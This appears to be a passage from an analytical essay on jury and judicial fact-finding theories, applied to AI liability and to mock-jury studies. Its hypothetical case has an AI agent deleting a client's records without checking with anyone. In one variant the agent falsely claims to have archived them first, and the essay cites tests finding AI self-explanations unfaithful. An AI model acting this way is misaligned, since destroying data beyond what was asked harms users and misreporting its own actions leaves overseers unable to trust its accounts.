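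The data-loss case closely resembles the case of the deleted files. The neighbour corresponds to the bakery, the restaurant owner to the firm, and the company to the supplier. But the neighbour could have protected his own data, and with the AI excluded, participants gave him 41% of the fault on average. A jury would have less reason to blame the bakery than participants had to blame the neighbour.

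Participants in the experiment first divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person, and they divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned rules that turn percentages of fault into money and divided the fault a third time.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Participants did so more often where the AI had contributed to the harm, in 40% of the usable responses about the manuscript and 37% of those about the lost data, compared with 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it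 35%, but added that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

To find out where the AI's share went, the researchers compared each second division with two baselines. Under the absolute baseline, the company takes over the AI's entire share. Under the proportional baseline, each remaining party's share grows by the same factor:

new share = old share × 100 / (100 − AI's share)

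Three participants happened to start with the same division for the leaked manuscript. One then matched the absolute baseline exactly, one matched the proportional baseline after rounding, and one chose the division in the last row.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original division | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Absolute baseline | 10% | 55% | 35% | None |
| Proportional baseline | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | None |
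| One participant's new division | 25% | 30% | 45% | None |

In that last row, the novelist gained 15 points and the editor 10 compared with the absolute baseline. The company's share fell even though an AI system it had built was no longer there to be blamed. Together, the novelist and the editor were still 17 points above the proportional baseline.

Participants had given the AI some fault in 97 responses. They moved fault to the victim, the user or both in 71 of these (73%), measured against the absolute baseline. The researchers could calculate the proportional baseline for 95 responses, and participants moved fault in this way in 26 of them (27%). Both calculations ignored very small differences.

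The 73% figure depends on the assumption that the company should absorb all of the AI's fault. Nguyen and colleagues use that assumption as a reference point without fully endorsing it, and participants were never told about it. American law often divides an insolvent party's share among everyone else in proportion to their fault, so a participant who did the same had not necessarily treated the victim unfairly. The 27% figure is better evidence that people actively shifted blame away from the company. But no group repeated the task with the AI still included, so ordinary second thoughts could explain some of the shift.

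Small shifts in fault can greatly change how much the victim receives. Suppose the law reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, and each defendant pays only for its own share. The novelist would be entitled to $90,000 under the absolute baseline but $75,000 under the division in the last row. If the editor had no money, the novelist would collect $55,000 in the first case and $30,000 in the second.

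The results suggest that jurors could blame an AI without believing that it has much of an inner life. At the end of the study, participants rated the AI systems they used in daily life on planning and self-control, and on the ability to feel pain and pleasure. These ratings correlated only weakly with the fault they had assigned to the AI (0.12 and 0.11), and both correlations could plausibly be zero. This test is indirect because participants rated familiar systems rather than the ones in the cases.

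Participants' views on whether a party should and could have prevented the harm predicted fault much better. The researchers took these two features from a theory of blame by Malle and colleagues. In the second phase, they compared pairs of parties who had unintentionally contributed to the harm. When one party had more of these features than the other, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% expected if the shares of fault were randomly reassigned. The features were much worse at predicting the size of each share.

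That looks like a working verdict match, in which people ask what each party should have done and assign fault accordingly. But the participants had just learned the legal tests, and they read one-line descriptions of key points, such as that the company could easily have made the system ask before deleting files. Jurors in a real trial would have to extract these points from days of testimony.

The case descriptions stayed the same throughout, but the law's list of who could be at fault changed. The new divisions in the second phase are therefore hard to attribute to a different story.

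### When the verdict changes the story

The third phase tested whether people adjust their findings once they see the resulting payments. Some participants learned a rule with a sharp cut-off. Under contributory negligence, for instance, a victim with even 1% of the fault gets nothing. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect everything he is owed from any defendant with any share of the fault. Two other rules used cut-offs of 50% and 51%. A comparison group learned rules without a cut-off. A live calculator showed all participants the payments their findings would produce.

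In the groups that learned a cut-off rule, only 10 of 258 responses crossed a line, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. None of the four rules had a significant effect alone, but taken together they raised the chance of a finding on the victim's side of the line by 3.9 percentage points (95% range 0.3 to 7.6).

Participants who crossed a threshold and gave an explanation did not mention the money. One had assigned the company 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript. After learning that a company with 51% could have to pay everything, this participant raised its share to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe. The case did not include this fact. Another participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to recover something, and gave almost the same explanation as before.

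In the story model, jurors form a story and then choose a verdict, but the participant who invented an assurance by the company seems to have started from the verdict. Similarly, a juror who wants the bakery to be paid could come to believe that the supplier must have known about the risk. These cases are too few to show how common this is, and some participants may simply have changed their minds.

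Nguyen and colleagues find it reassuring that such adjustments are rare. They propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, so that victims lose less when blame shifts from the AI to a user who can't pay. They acknowledge that this would not help when blame shifts to the victim alone.

### The nearest human

In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator who takes the blame when such a system fails, even if he had little control over what happened. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The operator similarly shields the technology and its maker from much of the blame.

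The office manager fits the part of the person who set events in motion much more easily than the supplier does. She wrote the last message before the deletion, jurors can imagine writing it themselves, and she can testify. The supplier's decision not to require confirmation came long before, and perhaps no particular person made it.

The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues partly supports Elish's idea. Of the 26 responses that shifted blame beyond the proportional baseline, 13 shifted it to the user alone, 10 to the victim alone and 3 to both. Elish's idea is about operators, so it predicts the shift to users but not the similar shift to victims. People may be looking for any human whose conduct they can easily judge.

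Zhai's *Not in Control, but Liable?* found that people hold the occupants of driverless cars more responsible for accidents than passengers in conventional taxis, although neither group is driving. The result held for participants from China and South Korea. It arose because people expected the occupants to foresee what could happen when someone uses a driverless car, not because they thought the occupants had more control.

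A lawyer could make the same argument against the bookkeeping firm by saying that anyone who gives an AI agent access to original records should know it might delete them. That is close to the foreseeability question in negligence, so a juror who blames the nearest human may think she is applying the law. Sometimes she will be right, because a firm that skips backups is at fault no matter how much its supplier also contributed.

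People do not always blame humans more than machines. Among the earlier studies that Nguyen and colleagues summarise, Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated system less when it shared the driving with a human and both made mistakes. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. The result seems to depend on what the human and the machine each did.

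### When the software saw what the radiologist missed

In two series of experiments on medical malpractice, the AI's output became a standard for judging a doctor, and the AI itself was not accused of anything.

The first was a 2025 study led by Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) reports that everyone answered the same yes-or-no question of whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what it had found and whether participants learned its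 error rate.

In 2026, Bernstein and colleagues used the brain-bleed case again with 282 new participants. This time the AI always flagged the scan as abnormal. Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result already available. The others read that he had interpreted it first without the AI and then with it, and had concluded both times that there was no bleed. The table combines the brain-bleed results from the two studies.

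| Study | What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| 2025 | The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| 2025 | The AI missed it too, and is wrong in 1% of the scans it calls clear | 34% |
| 2025 | The AI flagged the bleed | 73% |
| 2026 | The AI flagged it, and the radiologist read the scan once | 75% |
| 2026 | The AI flagged it, and the radiologist read the scan twice | 53% |

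The chest case showed a similar but smaller pattern. When the AI had flagged the abnormality, 79% sided with the family, compared with about 64 to 65% when the AI had missed it or the radiologist had used no AI. When the AI had missed it too, disclosing the AI's error rate lowered the figure to 56%. An AI that made the same mistake did not significantly help the radiologist in either case, compared with using no AI.

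The radiologist's own conclusion and the harm are the same in all of these versions, but the AI's flag adds a warning that the radiologist rejected. The flag also shows that the abnormality could be detected, which makes a better outcome easy to imagine. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* used the car's detection of the parked Tahoe in much the same way.

The legal question stayed the same, but participants may have applied it differently. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that participants in the second study learned that radiologists must use the care "ordinarily used by radiologists under the circumstances". Once a machine has flagged a scan, a juror may decide that those circumstances call for a second look, and so apply the same words more strictly. What counts as reasonable depends largely on the story, so these experiments can't fully separate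 the effect of the story from that of the legal standard.

The effect of the second reading is also hard to interpret. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says the study did not explore the reasons for it. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward the deliberate judgment in two readings and see one reading as passive deference to the machine. The first part is plausible, but the second is odd because the radiologist who looked once had overruled the machine. Jurors may instead have thought he was hasty.

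The error rates look more like an influence on the verdict match, since they add no event to the story. Bernstein's explanation is that people think AI "gets everything perfect" and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. This fits another version of the 2025 experiment, in which participants who learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms were less likely to side with the patient than those who had not heard this. But it doesn't fit the drop from 50% to 34%. A 1% error rate makes the AI look excellent, so those participants may have reasoned that any bleed it missed must have been very hard to see.

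Earlier work by Tobia and colleagues was more encouraging for doctors, finding the jury pool "surprisingly favorable" to the use of AI in precision medicine, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. The two findings are compatible if people approve of doctors who use AI but judge them harshly for rejecting a warning that proves correct.

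### The same accident in legal and everyday language

A cleaner test would keep the story fixed and change only the legal language. Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, registered an experiment in South Korea that comes close. Each of its 6,200 participants judged six traffic accidents, dividing responsibility and setting damages for pain and suffering. The defendant's vehicle was either fully autonomous or driven by a human. The researchers also varied the other party's fault, how well the autonomous vehicle could avoid accidents, and whether it had a safety feature such as an infrared camera.

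The researchers gave 4,200 participants cases written in legal terms such as "comparative negligence", and gave the other 2,000 versions that used everyday words about responsibility instead. If both groups blame autonomous vehicles more, the bias probably comes from how people ordinarily assign responsibility. If only the group that read the legal terms does, the legal setting may have produced the bias.

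Cho and colleagues completed the experiment in March 2026, but the registration gives no results. The researchers added the everyday version later and recruited its participants separately. Those participants did not watch the short video about civil litigation or the purpose of tort law that the others saw, so a difference between the groups could come from the video or the recruitment as well as the wording.

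### One verdict or four questions

Most American juries give a general verdict, deciding who wins without explaining why. In civil cases, a judge can instead ask for a special verdict, in which the jury answers a list of factual questions and the judge uses the answers to decide who wins. In the deleted-files case, the judge might ask whether the supplier could have foreseen accidental deletions, whether a reasonable confirmation step was available, and whether it would have saved the receipts. American courts do not use special verdicts to decide guilt in criminal cases, because the defendant has a right to the jury's own decision.

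Such a form should reduce the influence of a story if jurors normally accept or reject a case as a whole. It requires them to consider each element separately, including those that Hastie's students tended to skip.

*Diverging Decisions?* (2025) tested this with an invented defamation case. A maid sued her former employer for telling a potential employer that she was suspected of stealing jewellery, which later turned up in his house. In the first experiment, 267 people read a summary of the case. Some gave a general verdict, some gave a general verdict with written reasons either before or after deciding, and others gave a special verdict, in which they answered four questions but did not say who should win.

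About two thirds of all participants found for the maid, but the special-verdict group was much less likely to do so than any other. Giving reasons did not produce the same reduction, so the effect seems to come from dividing the decision into separate questions. The maid needed favourable answers to all four questions to win. In the special-verdict group, 68% agreed that the employer had made a defamatory statement and 68% agreed that it had injured her. Only 49% found that he had acted with malice or reckless disregard for her interests, so her success rate in that group could not exceed 49%.

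The groups reached different verdicts, although their impressions of the two sides' cases did not differ significantly. Participants apparently found the maid's case about as strong whichever form they used. This is some of the best evidence that the verdict match has an effect separate from how convincing the story is.

The second experiment used a recorded trial of about 75 minutes, and the juries deliberated over Zoom. The final analysis covered 220 jurors in 49 juries. The employer won in 93% of the juries that used the special form, which also required reasons for each answer, and in 41% of those that gave a general verdict.

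This contrast exaggerates the effect because some general-verdict juries deadlocked. They had to reach a unanimous verdict within thirty minutes, while juries using the special form did not need unanimity and so could not deadlock. The published percentages imply that 9 of the 22 general-verdict juries found for the employer, 5 found for the maid and 8 reached no decision. With the special form, 25 of 27 found for the employer and 2 for the maid. Among juries that decided, the maid won 36% of the time with a general verdict and 7% with the special form. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the maid won only seven times in total, so the estimate of its size is very imprecise.

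Other studies found effects in different directions. In a 1990 experiment by Wiggins and Breckler, on which the defamation case was based, special verdicts made no difference to liability and led to higher compensation. In Sood's criminal experiments, participants answered questions in sequence but also gave the final verdict. The questions led to more acquittals in one case, and in another their effect depended on the defendant's religion.

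*Diverging Decisions?* suggests that jurors may not have realised how their answers would affect the maid's claim. If so, the questions might only have prevented jurors from fitting their answers to the result they wanted, without improving their reasoning about each element. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the participant could raise the company's fault to exactly 51% because the calculator showed the threshold.

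In an AI case, a special verdict would also show which legal theory the jury had accepted, which the 33% finding against Tesla left unclear. It would limit the agent's stated reason mainly to the causation question, where it has some relevance. But the supplier would probably welcome the form more than the bakery would, because jurors might dislike a company whose agent destroyed six years of receipts, believe the agent's explanation, and still answer "no" when asked whether the supplier could have foreseen what the agent did.

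## Judges and rival theories of how facts are found

If the bakery and the supplier agreed to do without a jury, a judge would decide whether the agent really took "old files" to mean the whole folder. The judge would normally explain that finding in writing, so anyone could see which explanation the court had adopted. Such trials would be a good place to test the story model, if its account of how jurors reason also holds for judges.

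According to Griffin's *Narrative, Truth, and Trial* (2013), though, judges often present their findings as rational and objective. Their written reasons may therefore show how they justified a conclusion rather than how they reached it.

### Whether judges build stories too

Hastie and Pennington gave four trial judges two of the cases they had used with mock jurors. Like the jurors, the judges seemed to understand the evidence by summarising it as a narrative. But they already knew the elements of the likely verdicts, so they looked for facts on those points while still building the story, and inferred them if necessary. They also spent much more time than jurors considering whether each source was credible and how strongly the evidence supported each conclusion.

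In routine cases, the judges finished by comparing the story with cases they remembered. A judge might say that the case was very like an earlier one that had ended in a second-degree murder verdict, or that it was a typical bar fight and so couldn't be first-degree murder. The two psychologists had expected the judges to check the story against each element of the offence instead.

This habit could matter a lot in the deleted-files case, because few judges will remember a case about an AI agent. A judge who thinks of a careless clerk will ask about the firm's responsibility for its staff, while one who thinks of a faulty machine will ask about the supplier's design. The agent's stated reason will seem much more important to the first judge.

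Four judges can show very little about judges in general. If only half of all judges built narratives, all four judges in a random sample would still do so one time in sixteen. Hastie and Pennington nevertheless suggest that well-formed narratives influence judges too, and that judges may give completeness, plausibility and uniqueness too much weight. They may be right, but the pilot did not test these claims.

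Two larger experiments show that judges can respond to features of a case that should not matter, although neither examined how judges construct stories. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes one in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied how sympathetically the materials portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The sympathetic portrayal was legally irrelevant but still influenced the judges, though not students who decided the same case. The judges were reviewing another court's decision, so this is only indirect evidence about how judges find facts.

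The other experiment is closer to AI incidents. Rachlinski's *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* reports that 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one for an accident in the same circumstances. They also treated the same injuries as more serious when a self-driving vehicle had caused them.

The story model could explain the first result, because judges' beliefs about machines affect how plausible they find a story of careless driving. It has more trouble explaining the second, because a judge can't infer how badly someone was hurt from the identity of the driver. One of the rival theories explains that result more easily.

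### Judging one item at a time

The oldest rival is the running estimate against which Pennington and Hastie tested their own model. In its mathematical form, Bayes' rule, the fact-finder multiplies the current odds that a claim is true by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A judge might start with even odds that the manager's message caused the deletion. If a deletion two minutes later is nine times as probable when the message caused it as when it didn't, the odds become nine to one. In the belief-adjustment model, a looser version of this updating that Hogarth and Einhorn published in 1992, people may give recent evidence too much weight.

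In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado varied how often people gave judgments and which side's evidence came last. Their 159 participants read a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother wrongly convicted of killing her two sons. Each side had four items of evidence. Some participants gave a judgment after every item, and others after each side's full set.

Participants who judged the evidence item by item gave an average final probability of guilt of 67% when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% when the defence's did. Among those who judged whole sets, the order made no significant difference. The item-by-item judgments also stayed close to the results of applying Bayes' rule to each participant's own assessments of the evidence. Judgments of whole sets sometimes departed from the rule. When the defence's set came second, participants put the probability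 of guilt at 50%, while the rule gave 63%.

The agreement with Bayes' rule shows that people were consistent with their own assessments of the evidence, but those assessments may have been wrong. If each item of evidence keeps the same strength, Bayes' rule gives the same answer regardless of the order in which the items are presented, so items presumably seemed stronger when they came late than they would have earlier.

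These results resemble Pennington and Hastie's finding that the way researchers ask for judgments affects how people reason. Qiao and Lagnado say they did not design the experiment to decide between the two theories. Still, it raises the question of whether judges, who rule on objections and take notes throughout a trial, come closer than jurors to judging item by item.

### When the verdict changes the evidence

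Dan Simon, a law professor and psychologist, argues that the facts push a person towards a conclusion and that the emerging conclusion changes how the person sees the facts. *A Third View of the Black Box* (Simon, 2004) applies this theory, called coherence-based reasoning, to trials.

Researchers represent this as a network in which each item of evidence and each possible verdict is a point. Points that fit together strengthen each other, and points that conflict weaken each other. The network adjusts repeatedly until it settles. By then, the evidence for one side looks better than it did at the start, and the evidence for the other looks worse. Simon and Read (2023) extend the theory beyond the courtroom in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*.

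In the basic experiment, reported in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) asked college students how far they agreed with several arguments, then showed them a legal case to which the arguments applied. After reaching a verdict, the students answered the same questions again, and their opinions had moved towards the side they had chosen.

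Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, used a similar method with a case about money stolen from a company safe. In their second study, 332 participants rated the evidence in everyday settings, judged the case, and rated the evidence again. The ratings moved towards the verdict by an average of 0.57 points on a scale from −5 to 5. The shift is modest, and some of it could be justification after the fact, because participants gave the second ratings after reaching a verdict.

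The same study counts against a simple version of the theory, in which an early leaning determines the conclusion. Halfway through, the researchers asked some participants which way they leaned.

| Evidence seen first | Leaned towards guilty halfway | Final estimate that he was guilty | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 60% | 53% | 33% |
| Mixed | 27% | 60% | 45% |
| Exculpatory | 12% | 64% | 58% |

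People who had leaned most towards guilt were the least likely to convict, so the later evidence outweighed the early impression. This also conflicts with Qiao and Lagnado's result, because order still mattered even though these participants gave their verdict only at the end. The two experiments used different cases, and both had far less evidence than a real trial.

Coherence-based reasoning could explain the odd result about injuries. A judge who has decided that the self-driving vehicle was at fault may then see everything about the accident as worse, including the harm. Rachlinski's own explanation, which could also be true, is that judges may feel suspicion or animosity towards such vehicles.

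The theory of explanatory coherence may be compatible with the story model. In *The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model*, Byrne (1995) put stories told by Pennington and Hastie's jurors into ECHO, a computer program that works out which of several claims fit together best. He reports that the program reached the same verdicts as the jurors. *Evaluating Explanations in Law, Science, and Everyday Life* reviews the theory behind such programs, which use simple artificial neural networks to simulate how people compare explanations.

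Byrne's result is weaker than it sounds because he gave the program the jurors' own stories. A story in which Johnson went back for revenge already points to murder. Byrne's more interesting finding is that linking the stories to the trial testimony, though it was inconsistent, made the stories of two jurors with very different verdicts more coherent. Adding evidence to an AI case could likewise strengthen both sides' stories.

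### Safe rules, best explanations and reliable sources

Willem Wagenaar, Peter van Koppen and Hans Crombag developed the theory of anchored narratives in the Netherlands, where professional judges decide criminal cases. They agreed that fact-finders look for a good story, but argued that evidence must also connect the story's important parts to general rules about the world that are safe to rely on, such as "a fingerprint on a glass usually means that the person touched it". They supported the theory mainly with studies of doubtful criminal cases, and it covers both how judges reason and how they should.

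On this theory, the agent's explanation of its own actions supports the bakery's story only if a rule such as "AI agents usually report the real reasons for their actions" is safe. The tests of faithfulness suggest that this rule isn't safe. The rule "Activity logs usually record the commands that ran" is safer, though the Post Office prosecutions show that even rules of this kind need checking.

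Relative plausibility is a theory of fact-finding by the evidence scholars Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen. In their account, which Griffin summarises, fact-finders compare the parties' explanations and ask which one, if true, would best account for the evidence. They don't assign a probability to each element of a claim. An explanation is better if it is consistent and simple, covers more kinds of facts, agrees with what people already believe, and needs fewer special assumptions.

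Griffin illustrates the difference with the trial of Mark Jensen, whom a Wisconsin jury convicted in 2008 of murdering his wife, Julie. She had left a letter that named him as the first suspect if anything happened to her. The prosecution said she had feared him, while Jensen claimed she was depressed, killed herself and framed him in revenge. A juror updating a probability would ask how much the letter raised the chance of murder, while a juror using relative plausibility would ask whether murder or suicide better explained the letter and the rest of the evidence.

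Pardo and Allen (2007) cite Pennington and Hastie's research as evidence that jurors rely mainly on explanations. The best experimental evidence for the story model therefore also supports relative plausibility, and cannot favour one theory over the other. The clearest difference between them is that relative plausibility does not require an explanation to be a narrative. Under that theory, a court could accept an engineer's account of a software fault even if it had no characters or goals.

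The last rival theory keeps stories but adds an explicit check on their sources. In *Telling Stories*, Lagnado (2021) proposes combining the story model with causal models, which are diagrams of what influences what, and extending it to cover how people evaluate evidence. Lagnado cites as a warning the Sally Clark case, in which the prosecution's narrative prevailed over the correct use of statistics. This approach has some support from experiments, including Shengelia and Lagnado's, in which people updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

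A small calculation shows what source reliability adds. Let r be the probability that the agent's explanations are faithful. If they are not, let q be the probability that it would give this particular reason anyway, because it sounds sensible. Assuming that the agent's reliability does not depend on the true reason, the likelihood ratio for its statement is

(r + (1 − r)q) / ((1 − r)q)

Suppose q is 0.8 and the judge starts with even odds that the stated reason is the real one. Hearing the statement raises the probability to 92% if r is 0.9, 69% if r is 0.5, and 57% if r is 0.2. The sentence on the manager's screen is equally fluent in all three cases. The story model does not represent r separately, and Hastie and Pennington themselves think that jurors give too little weight to the credibility of sources.

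### Griffin's case for a hybrid

Griffin accepts that jurors use stories but argues that they do not rely on stories alone. In her account, jurors use stories to form possible versions of events, then consider which version was more likely to produce the evidence they have heard. When the two processes conflict, the fast, intuitive one often prevails, especially in difficult cases. Deliberation can counteract it, because a juror needs reasons to defend a view to eleven other people.

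Parts of a trial also work against a simple narrative. Lawyers tell stories in opening statements, but they pick apart each other's stories in cross-examination, and their closing arguments are at least partly logical. Griffin draws on legal theory and general research on reasoning rather than her own experiments, so her account is more useful for describing what the story model omits than as a precise alternative. It does not specify how much each process contributes to a verdict.

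She also shows that narrative affects what judges admit. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), a man charged with possessing a gun as a convicted felon offered to admit his earlier conviction so that the jury would not learn it was for a violent assault. The Supreme Court sided with him, but it also said that prosecutors may generally offer evidence "to tell a story of guiltiness" as well as to prove the separate elements of a crime. A lawyer for the bakery could similarly argue that jurors need to hear the agent's reply to follow the events. The supplier would answer that a reply sent on Monday was not part of what happened on Friday.

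### Three cases that could separate the theories

In the first test case, the agent's explanation is that it copied the receipts to an archive and then deleted the folder because the firm had finished with the customer, but the log shows no copying. In the second, the log records every action, but no reasoning trace or self-account gives a motive. In the third, two experts offer equally good reconstructions. One says the agent misunderstood "old files", and the other says it meant to delete a subfolder and named the wrong one.

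The table derives what each theory would lead us to expect. None of its predictions comes from an experiment on AI.

| Theory | Fluent self-account contradicted by the log | Complete log, no motive | Two equally good reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story model | Jurors reject the copying but may keep the stated reason if they have no other | Jurors supply a motive or become less confident | Less confidence in either |
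| Step-by-step updating | The log reduces belief in the account, perhaps more if it comes last | The gap matters only if a motive would probably have left evidence | Belief stays near even, or favours the one heard last |
| Coherence-based reasoning | Jurors who favour the account trust the log less, and others trust it more | Jurors read unclear entries to fit the verdict they favour | Each juror becomes confident in one, and the jury may split |
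| Anchored narratives | Fact-finders reject the copying if the rule behind the log is safer | The log proves the deletion but not the reason | Neither is proved if both rest on equally safe rules |
| Relative plausibility | The account loses to a rival that also explains the log | An incomplete explanation wins if the other side's is worse | A tie, so the side with the burden of proof loses |
| Causal model with source reliability | The false claim about copying also reduces belief in the stated reason | The log can prove the deletion without a motive | Belief is divided between them |
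| **Where predictions coincide** | All except coherence-based reasoning: most people reject the copying | All: people can accept that the deletion happened | All except coherence-based reasoning: no firm belief in either |

The theories agree in the bottom row, which limits what a result there can prove. If mock jurors reject an account because the log contradicts it, that fits the story model, but almost any sensible theory predicts the same. It would be more useful to test whether they also stop believing the agent's reason. The causal model predicts that they will, while under the story model they may keep believing it until somebody offers a better one.

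In the third case, the relevant measure is confidence. Students in the order experiment were most confident after hearing two well-ordered stories, and coherence-based reasoning explains this better than the principle of uniqueness does. If they settled on one story and gave less weight to the evidence for the other, a strong rival story would not necessarily have left them in doubt.

The second case is the most likely to support the story model. Researchers could add a stated motive but tell jurors that the system's explanations are no better than guesses. Under step-by-step updating or the causal model, the motive should then barely change jurors' confidence. If jurors still became more confident, that would suggest they value completeness for its own sake. Relative plausibility would be harder to rule out, since a fuller explanation can also seem a better one.

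### The missing experiment

We know of no experiment that varies the completeness, consistency or plausibility of an AI system's explanation and then measures verdicts, although one may exist in the psychological or medical literature. The available studies each lack some part of this design.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) comes closest. Participants read about a company whose AI system rejected a job applicant called Taylor. The system gave no explanation, gave her lack of experience as the reason, or gave the fact that she was a woman as the reason. Participants then rated how much they blamed the system, its developers and its users, which is different from reaching a verdict. The study varied whether the system gave a reason and whether that reason was acceptable, but not how well the reason fit the other evidence.

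Nguyen and colleagues and the South Korean experiment in *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* came closer to measuring verdicts, but neither varied an AI system's explanation. Evidence about human experts is more favorable to the story model. Across three mock-jury experiments with 1,853 participants, satisfaction with an expert's explanation was the only consistent predictor of how expert the witness seemed, and perceived expertise predicted verdicts. But an explanation can satisfy jurors for many reasons besides its qualities as a story, and the experiments tested human witnesses rather than AI systems.

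### Why simulated jurors can't fill the gap

Researchers could run the missing experiment in an afternoon by asking language models to act as jurors, but the results would be hard to trust, as comparisons between models and people show.

*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeated a human mock-jury experiment about an alleged sexual assault, using GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' estimates of the probability of guilt averaged about 64%, compared with 59% for people. But the models voted guilty in only 21% of their 2,304 responses, while people voted guilty 49% of the time. A simulation could therefore roughly match people's beliefs about guilt and still be badly wrong about how they turn those beliefs into verdicts.

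The models' guilt ratings also varied far too little, both between models and within each model. Their standard deviation was between 3 and 12 points, compared with 22 to 32 for people. The story model is partly a theory of why jurors who hear the same evidence disagree, so a simulation without realistic disagreement leaves out much of what the theory should explain.

In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) had about 1,200 people rate how incriminating a confession was, from 0 to 10. They then gave three models each person's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education, and asked for that person's rating.

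| Source of the rating | Average error | Average tendency |
|---|---|---|
| The human average, used for everyone | 2.03 | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | 0.04 too low |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | 0.81 too high |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | 2.34 too low |

Guessing the average human rating every time would have beaten all three models, but Harrington and Stillwell got considerably better results from an open model after training it on their human data. The paper's title comes from an earlier attempt in which the researchers let models invent their own jurors, and one model produced the manager from the television comedy *The Office*.

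Other comparisons are mixed. Holland & Hart's *Should AI Jurors Assess Your Case* quotes a 2025 analysis by Schweitzer and Salerno, who found that the predictions of commercial AI jurors in two cases differed from human decisions, from each other and from one attempt to the next. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), simulated jurors showed some familiar human patterns, such as early impressions that were hard to shift, but the study did not simulate deliberation.

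In the most favourable result, a simulated jury broadly agreed with a human one about an invented civil case at a live contest in Nashville in March 2026 (Reeves and Yeykelis, 2026). Yeykelis runs the company that supplied the simulation, and so has an interest in the result. Agreement in one trial could also easily be luck.

All the models in the numerical comparisons are now old, and current ones may imitate people better. But a more capable model may also reason less like a juror. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4o was a poor substitute for the judges because it applied the law correctly, following precedent and ignoring the sympathetic portrayal that had influenced them.

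Simulated jurors are also difficult to use as a test of the story model, because language models were probably trained on descriptions of Pennington and Hastie's work and could reproduce its predictions without the process it describes. A model might also respond to text written by another AI system differently from the way people do. To find out, researchers would have to compare simulated jurors with human ones on this type of case, which requires the missing human experiment.
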